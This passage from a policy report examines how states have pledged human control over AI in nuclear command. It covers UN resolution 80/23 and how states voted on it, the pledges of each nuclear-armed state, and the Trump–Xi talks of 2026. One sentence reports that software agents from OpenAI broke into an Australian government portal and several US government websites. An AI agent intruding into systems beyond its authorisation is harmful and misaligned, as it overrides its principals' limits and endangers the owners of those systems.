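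Cotton's account of STRATCOM's missing staff and computing platforms supports this argument. Routines are also somewhat easier to observe than code, because they involve manuals, schools and large numbers of people. But the Pentagon's 2026 orders were meant to speed up adoption. Slow absorption is also less reassuring for software already in service, because an update could change it without any new unit or equipment for a rival to notice.

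## Votes at the United Nations and the positions of the other nuclear states, 2023–2026

Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and the Lima statement did not commit them to anything. The United States had begun seeking a commitment from more states almost two years earlier. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices that it invited other governments to endorse. One paragraph repeated the promise of human control over nuclear use that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. The final version, which the United States issued that November with the support of dozens of governments, did not include that paragraph. The remaining text covered military AI in general, including testing, operator training and the ability to switch off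 a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The most likely reason for the cut is that Washington wanted many signatures. Almost all the governments it wanted to sign have no nuclear weapons, so by accepting the paragraph they would have been making promises about forces they do not have. Some may also have disliked a text that treated nuclear use as a sovereign decision. Both explanations are inferences from who signed, and the next summit on military AI is evidence against both.

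The Seoul summit of September 2024 was the second in a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. GZERO Media reported that 60 of the about 100 governments present accepted the nuclear pledge. Most of the 60 had no nuclear weapons. They may have found the pledge easier to accept as one item in a long document from a South Korean host than in a declaration written in Washington.

Three of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed, but China did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). The Arms Control Association also lists Pakistan among the endorsers. On paper, Pakistan thus accepted a broader promise than the one China made in Lima two months later.

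The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Governments can also skip such summits, but they find it harder to avoid the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the rest.

### What resolution 80/23 demands

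Mexico began consulting other governments about a resolution on AI and nuclear command in July 2025. It submitted a draft that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more sponsors followed, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, according to the UN library's record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons, though nuclear powers once tested them in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the draft as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

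Mexico's delegate tried to make the resolution easy to accept by saying that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted how much ambition the draft had lost. It complained that the nuclear states had still "elected to turn their back", as recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

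The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice, and establish that no system will start a decision on nuclear use by itself. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

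The demand is much broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to all of NC3, not only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "including" means that it also covers older equipment without AI. The Western promise of 2022, which the Seoul document repeated, is broader than the Lima sentence but narrower than the demand.

| Question | Lima statement, 2024 | Western pledge, 2022 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
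|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person make the launch decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover software that rates a missile warning? | Not clearly | Yes, if the rating is critical to informing the decision | Yes |
| Does it cover software that carries routine traffic between command posts? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Should states publish how they keep control? | No | No | Yes, as a request |
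| Should states work out shared definitions? | No | No | Yes, as a request |

The Assembly did not define "oversight". The Arms Control Association contrasts a human in the loop with a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first. Most of NC3 could meet the Assembly's demand only if this weaker form of oversight is enough, because nobody could approve each calculation that turns satellite signals into a missile track. It would be far too little for the launch order, because a person who failed to react in time would have allowed a nuclear strike. A state could comply with the paragraph under either interpretation, and the Assembly did not specify which one applies to which part of the system.

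The second paragraph would do more to fill the gaps left in Lima. A government that followed it would have to explain how it keeps control. The Assembly asks for reports on this to international meetings, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". But the paragraph is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", a term that in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers only the five permanent members of the Security Council. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it asked nothing of India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea in this paragraph, although the general demand in the first paragraph is not limited to those five states.

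The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also takes note of the broader British and French commitment, but omits that the United States made the same commitment in the same paper. The Assembly asked for this broader commitment rather than the narrower one in the Lima statement. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that the resolution is not legally binding, so the strong verb "demands" creates no legal obligation.

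### How states voted

The General Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella's *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the Central African Republic as the ninth opponent.

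Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six opposed the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly voted on several related texts the same day, and comparing the totals helps show what was unusual about this one.

| Resolution, 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
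| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |

Resolution 80/23 received 49 fewer votes in favour than the resolution on military AI in general, and almost the same number as the resolution on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, which outlaws the weapons and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. This suggests that many governments treated 80/23 as a disarmament text more than an AI text, although the totals do not show whether the same states supported both resolutions. Forty-five states voted against the ban treaty resolution and nine voted against 80/23, so at least 36 governments that opposed the ban treaty resolution did not vote against the demand for human control.

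The Assembly also voted separately on two paragraphs of 80/23, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. One, in the preamble, covered the technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunctions, intrusions and "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs), and passed by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the next year's agenda and passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

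Neither separate vote concerned the demand for human control. Britain, France, Russia and the United States all asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. Any of them could have requested a vote on the first paragraph and supported it before opposing the whole resolution, but none did. Their votes against the resolution are therefore not votes against human control as such, but the four states passed up an easy way to make that clear.

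### Why three states that had promised human control voted no

On the day of the committee vote, France explained its position jointly with Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) states their objection in one sentence, saying that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence repeats the three states' promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use.

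The objection has some basis in the text. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament, such as better verification and more transparency, but not that AI might help officers recognise a false alarm or find a fault in their own command system. A government investing in AI for those purposes could reasonably find the text one-sided.

Several other governments shared the complaint but did not vote against the resolution. Australia told the committee that the text needed more balance and more on the opportunities of AI, but voted for it. Switzerland made a similar point about AI's potential to reduce the risk of nuclear war and also voted yes. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The three Western nuclear states have not explained why the same objection required them to vote no.

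The wider scope of the resolution might account for the difference. In their own pledge, the three governments promised human control only over "critical" actions, and each can decide which actions those are. Under the resolution, they would have accepted control and oversight over NC3 as a whole, along with a request to publish how it works. They did not give this reason, although the same statement contains detailed objections to the wording of other resolutions. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour. This is equally plausible, but the three governments did not give that reason either.

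The United States also objected more broadly to the United Nations governing AI. It supported the general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. Klare reports that its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". According to Bjertén and Varella, it also argued that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty.

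Those remarks cannot explain the three governments' joint position on nuclear command, because they concerned the other resolution, which Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on. The remarks do suggest that the Trump administration would have been hard to win over even with a paragraph praising AI.

### Russia's objection

Russia voted the same way for different reasons. The day before the committee vote, its delegate said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should lead any discussion of such a sensitive matter. He also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He argued that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to many interpretations.

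The point about definitions is serious, and supporters of the resolution partly shared it. Switzerland told the committee that the text neither dealt with what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons nor described the follow-up work concretely enough. It abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, which in its view confused ordinary digital risks with those particular to AI. India also mentioned concepts on which governments lack a common understanding.

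But Russia's argument would rule out the Lima statement, in which neither Washington nor Beijing defined its terms. It would also rule out Russia's own statements on human control in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. Russia left its terms undefined there, six months after its delegate had criticised that practice. The report stated that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in a machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. It added that the country's highest political and military leaders exercise strict oversight.

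The two positions are compatible if Russia's real objection is to outsiders choosing the words. Russia can interpret its own sentence as it likes, but other states might try to enforce theirs. In an earlier comment to the UN on military AI in general, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

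Russia's formula is also weaker than it first appears, because a "decisive role" for human judgment "in the field of nuclear weapons" does not exclude a machine from any particular step. Perimeter would probably satisfy it, perhaps even without a crew in the bunker.

### China, India and Pakistan

China's abstention is the most surprising of the three, because the Assembly had specifically welcomed the promise China made in Lima. According to RSIS, China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear states. Abstaining let China avoid endorsing the resolution's broad demand without joining the United States in opposing a text that quotes a Chinese commitment. China also had less to lose than Washington from appearing hesitant, because six nuclear-armed states had voted no.

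India also abstained. In its written explanation, India (2025) declared that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It accepted that the use of AI in nuclear command systems raises questions, but called the subject very complex and argued that AI could also improve these systems. It added that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology.

In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, stated the commitment more broadly, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", according to the Arms Control Association. Read literally, this would include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads as well as the decision to fire them. It may equally be a looser wording of the earlier commitment, not intended to broaden it. Neither version covers the warning systems and planning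 software that inform a decision.

Pakistan has argued for stricter rules on military AI than most nuclear-armed states. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. He said that in the brief military conflict with India four months earlier, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another, along with fast cruise missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads.

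Pakistan's delegation expressed a similar concern in the First Committee that autumn, calling military AI "a present and urgent challenge" that could push decisions beyond human control. It nevertheless abstained on 80/23, partly because it thought the resolution too narrow. According to RSIS, Pakistan complained that the text covered AI in NC3 but not the other ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. This fits Asif's example, in which the danger came from conventional weapons. A state that cannot tell whether an incoming cruise missile is nuclear may have to decide on retaliation even though its own command system is working perfectly. Pakistan also objected that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

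Mexico could not meet all of these demands. Mentioning the benefits of AI might have pleased India and the Western states. Adding conventional weapons would have suited Pakistan but made the text even harder for the others to accept. Removing the request to publish policies might have helped with Pakistan, and possibly with China, but would have given supporters such as Egypt even less of what they wanted.

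In its submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan supported the principle of "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The wording is closer to a recommendation for others than to a promise about Pakistan's own forces, although Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul document partly offsets this.

### Israel and North Korea

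Israel and North Korea voted against resolution 80/23, and neither appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of governments that explained their votes. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of national positions covers seven nuclear-armed states, but not these two.

Israel has a particular reason for silence, because it has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to an admission. In the First Committee it explained its votes on several nuclear resolutions, including those on the Middle East, the ban treaty and nuclear testing, but not on this one. It also opposed the resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons, so its objection was probably not about nuclear weapons alone.

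North Korea's law on nuclear forces of September 2022 keeps them under human control by giving Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" could mean that a computer fires the missiles, or that officers hold orders in advance and carry them out once they lose contact with Kim, much as the Perimeter crew would have acted without a leader to consult.

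Either arrangement would serve the same purpose as Perimeter. North Korea has more reason than most states to fear a strike on its leadership, because its arsenal is small and its government is highly centralised. A promise of human control made to other states would therefore be most informative coming from North Korea, which is also among the states least likely to make one. Its delegate told the First Committee that no resolution should question the country's nuclear status or put it up for discussion. He was objecting to other texts, but his argument applies to any outside scrutiny of how North Korea would order a launch.

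### National reports and a failed conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. One state can therefore block the document, whereas in the General Assembly the nuclear states could vote against a text but not block it. The 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed final document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its main contribution on human control was the national reports that governments had prepared for it.

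The Trump administration renewed the 2022 commitment in its May 2026 report, with slightly different wording. It promised to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2022 version had covered "all actions critical to" those tasks. Without that phrase, the new commitment could require a person at every step or only at some point in the process. The administration renewed it while loosening other limits on military AI.

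France placed the joint 2022 pledge in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, and has no separate formula. Britain has its own formula in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which is unusual in specifying *political* control. Under that wording, a military officer's approval would not be enough to launch without an order from an elected leader. The British formula is less explicit than the joint pledge about whether software could shape the information that reaches the prime minister.

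| State | Vote on 80/23 | Most recent or most specific public wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing decisions (2026) |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| Britain | Against | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (2022) |
| France | Against | Human control of all critical actions (2022, cited again in 2026) |
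| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| India | Abstained | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use |
| Israel | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | No pledge; a 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation |

In May 2024 an American official said that a statement by all five permanent members of the Security Council would be very welcome. Two years later each of the five had made some public commitment to human control, but they had still not made a joint one. The Arms Control Association calls the result a "broad but loose consensus". It is loose enough that a warning system that sent the president a single AI-generated rating might break the American commitment but not the Chinese or Russian one.

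The five have held talks on nuclear risks since 2009 and could use them to compare their wording. When the Future of Life Institute described the talks in early 2025, AI in nuclear command was not on the agenda.

### Small groups and universal votes

Nuclear-armed states have committed to more in small groups than in large ones. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in 2022, and the United States and China agreed on the narrowest in 2024. Mexico and its co-sponsors cited both in the preamble to resolution 80/23 because no larger group had made a comparable promise. Many more states endorsed the Western wording at the Seoul summit, but Pakistan was the only additional nuclear-armed state among them.

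Because they negotiated alone, Washington and Beijing did not have to satisfy Pakistan about conventional weapons or Egypt about disarmament. They reached agreement by settling on a sentence so narrow that it hardly covers warning and planning, where AI is most likely to enter nuclear command. The General Assembly's resolution addressed those areas directly, but none of the states that would have to change their practices voted for it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

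The vote may have done harm. Before October 2025, Britain, France and the United States could present themselves as the leading supporters of human control. Now a Chinese or Russian diplomat can answer their appeals by pointing out that the three countries opposed a UN resolution demanding it. Supporters of disarmament worried that rules for nuclear command might make the weapons look acceptable. Zimbabwe said it had voted yes "not as a license" for any use or threat of use. The sponsors guarded against that reading by repeating in three of the four operative paragraphs that the rules apply only until states have eliminated their arsenals.

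The vote did, however, make governments explain their positions. India made its plain statement about human decisions when explaining its abstention, and the three Western states renewed their pledge while defending their opposition. No summit or private negotiation had required either statement. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies, and within six months the United States and Russia had both done so in some form.

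The evidence does not show that the resolution prompted those two reports. States routinely submit reports before a review conference, and the American one largely repeats a policy from 2022. The resolution is more likely to have influenced Russia's report, which referred specifically to nuclear weapons, whereas Russia's earlier comment to the UN had dealt with weapons in general. But Russia also knew that Washington had asked for such a statement in 2024 and that China had made one. Outsiders cannot tell which of these influences mattered, if any.

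Russia wants nuclear-armed states to settle definitions among themselves first, and Switzerland wants the follow-up work specified. The two approaches might work better together than either has alone. A group of five could draft a shared account of which steps in a launch sequence need human approval and which need only supervision, then bring it to the General Assembly, which had scheduled the subject for autumn 2026. In July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

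## The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Under Donald Trump, the United States reaffirmed its promise to keep a human in the loop, in Senate testimony in 2025 and in a report in May 2026. But that promise covers only American forces, while the Lima statement was an understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, who had since left office. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, but the main published accounts do not repeat the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons.

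### Beijing, May 2026

On 19 May, a few days after Trump left Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, a summary in The Telegraph India, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. The two governments probably differed only in emphasis, since both spent the summer preparing for the talks.

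The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has much reason to strike first or to build more weapons in fear of the other. Here the phrase describes the whole relationship, including trade, and commits neither side to anything on nuclear forces. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' summaries and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". The talks on human control that autumn had a similar result.

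In July Reuters reported that officials would discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. This would be the first such dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the leaders to focus on the risks of the most advanced models and on intellectual property, which would include American complaints about Chinese companies copying models. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, but Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead.

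### What the experts proposed

The year's most specific proposals on human control came from outside government. Shortly before Xi's visit, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments) that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019.

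Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wanted explicit rules barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protections for energy, finance and health care.

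The Lima statement already covers Jiang's first rule. The rule on attacking nuclear command would be new and would address a danger that the statement does not cover. Neither author would forbid such an attack if a person ordered it, so neither military would have to give up a target. That makes the rule easier for both to accept.

But controlling how an attack starts may not be enough. A program that an officer had approved for use against an ordinary military network could still spread into nuclear command by itself. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human approval whenever the program reached a new kind of target, or require designers to limit where it can spread. The victim could not check either requirement, because it would see the damage but not who had approved what.

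Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. A shared definition would fix the main weakness of the Lima statement. But requiring one at the time might have prevented the statement, since Washington and Beijing were able to agree on one sentence partly because neither had to explain what it meant.

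His third proposal was a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Suppose one country's defensive software automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other's treats the response as an attack and retaliates. A quick message that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation might stop the exchange. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing US-Chinese military hotline works in a crisis. She wrote in January that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

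Her objection is more damaging to hotline warnings from Beijing than to those from Washington. If an American system malfunctioned, Washington could send a warning without waiting for a reply, and Chinese officials could read it even if nobody had permission to answer. A warning about a Chinese malfunction would first have to pass through the hierarchy that Freeman describes, unless Chinese leaders had authorised duty officers in advance to send certain notices.

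Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. In China, the obvious office to consider them is the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who came from none of these, took the lead with China in September.

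### Washington, September 2026

The weekend before the summit, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent presented it as a move towards transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate lists of results. The American column below follows the White House fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and itemised in HK01's *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單 重申美中經貿、AI等合作* (2026). The Chinese column combines an eight-point list from the state news agency Xinhua with the Chinese readout quoted by Lonergan.

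| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Chinese-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control | Not listed | AI "must be kept under human control" |
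| Military crisis communication | Not listed | The two militaries will soon sign a memorandum |
| Arms control talks with Russia | Trump pushed for them | Not listed |

"Super intelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump says the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "SI", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "AI".

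The two governments thus agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, while human control appeared only in the Chinese account. Lonergan sees a similarity between the Chinese wording and the Lima agreement, but it is a loose one, because Xi was speaking about AI in general and did not mention weapons. At the welcome ceremony he said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control and serves the well-being of the people", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

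Washington may have found a general statement that all AI must remain under human control harder to accept than a promise about nuclear weapons. Two days before the talks, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". He had called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Americans who favour regulation could have quoted the general statement if the president had made it, but a promise about nuclear launches was much less useful to them. His administration had renewed such a promise in May.

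The incident channel suited Trump because it did not require American companies to slow down or share their technology. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the agreement left out details the channel needed to work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had the same weakness.

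Recent events had given both governments a reason to want such a channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that software agents from the American company OpenAI had broken into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If such an agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether it was a company's mistake or an American intelligence operation. American officials might not know until the company had investigated. Useful rules would therefore have to let a government report an incident before it understood the cause.

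### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's text, reports him as saying that the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

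Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was close to what Xi had said in September, and a senior American official was now saying it in a prepared text. But Bessent was describing an agenda, and an exchange of best practices shows each government how the other approaches a problem while leaving both free to continue as before. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

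The speech leaves some doubt about which meetings counted as part of the dialogue. Both September announcements referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that officials counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Korea Times had already taken the promised November exchange to be that meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but it is unclear whether specialists from the two governments also met separately. They could have compared testing methods in detail only in a separate session.

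The incident channel was also unfinished on 19 November, eight weeks after the presidents agreed to create it, when Veja reported that the details were still to be settled in the coming days.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent, who had been at the meeting, told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

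No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, as VOA reported the following week. In Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed.

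Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, since most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons. The first of his three sentences applies to "any" military decision that AI makes, while the other two apply only to major ones. The third concerns the start of an operation, which would leave machines free to make decisions once it was under way. The table compares the Lima sentence with what Bessent said.

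| Case | Lima sentence | Bessent's account of Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| AI drafts the only nuclear options a president sees | Allowed | Probably allowed, because a person still chooses |
| AI starts a missile attack on air bases | Not covered | Ruled out |
| A commander sends out a drone swarm, and the drones choose their targets | Not covered | Allowed if only the launch matters, but not if people must take part in "any" decision |
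| A ship's computer shoots down an incoming missile | Not covered | Allowed if the action is not "major", but not if people must take part in "any" decision |
| An autonomous program damages a rival's nuclear command | Not covered | Ruled out only if a cyber operation can be "major" |

The drone swarm and the ship's defences are the cases that armed forces face in practice. Warships have long been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew may react too slowly, and it is unlikely that either president meant to forbid this. The narrower reading, in which people must take part only in major decisions, is therefore more plausible, though it leaves each military to decide what "major" means.

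"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who switched on a system a month before it fired was involved in some sense, and so was a technician who maintained it. The Lima sentence is vague, but "control" implies at least that a person could have prevented the result. So although a nuclear launch is a major military action, the Shenzhen understanding would be a poor replacement for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

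The Shenzhen outcome is also weaker in form than the Lima one. Both governments published the same phrase about nuclear weapons on the same day after Lima, but the only detailed account after Shenzhen came from Bessent, a member of the American delegation, speaking on television. His department has no authority over American forces, so his words were not an instruction to the Pentagon, and a Chinese officer could not cite them.

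The difference between the two accounts has three plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have omitted it, as they omitted the sentence on military AI from their main readout in Lima. Xi may have made only his usual general remark, which Bessent then applied to military decisions. Or the presidents may have talked loosely enough for both versions to be fair summaries. Trump's comments fit the last explanation. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

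Bessent had a motive to overstate the agreement, since the trip produced few other results and he described it as one of the main achievements. But he is unlikely to have invented it, because Beijing could have contradicted him and the idea matches existing Chinese policy. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Beijing probably had no objection to the principle, which makes its decision not to publish the agreement more interesting. A written promise about all major military action would apply to a war over Taiwan, and Chinese commanders might not want to settle in advance how much automation they could use.

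Trump's position on rules remained unclear. In Shenzhen he told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but he also said "we have to watch it". According to a Fox News report carried by Mint, he said that he and Xi both want regulations. These remarks are consistent if he objects to international bodies making rules but not to an understanding between two presidents. That would also explain why the United States could vote at the United Nations against a demand for human control and announce something similar with China a year later.

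### The declaration with Putin

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi that afternoon for the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They issued a joint declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the versions on the three governments' websites were nearly identical, differing mainly in the order of the names.

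The text, which Global Times published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

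The published declaration does not mention AI or human control, although Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI. The omission matters because each of the three governments had already made its own statement about human control of nuclear weapons, and they could have repeated the Lima sentence without changing anything they do. Russia's complaint that nobody has defined "human control" may have been an obstacle, or nobody may have proposed including the sentence.

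The leaders did repeat a sentence that Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and put into a joint statement with the Soviet Union the following year. The five permanent members of the Security Council also repeated it in January 2022. It has remained in use for four decades partly because it requires no action. After the meeting, Putin similarly acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

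The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could be more useful. It has no date, format or agenda, but it is a change for China, which left American proposals on the subject unanswered in 2023 and 2024 and has always refused three-way talks on reducing weapons. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said working-level officials from the three countries would stay in touch. If they meet, they could compare their countries' promises on human control without needing a new mandate. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

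### A test of persistence

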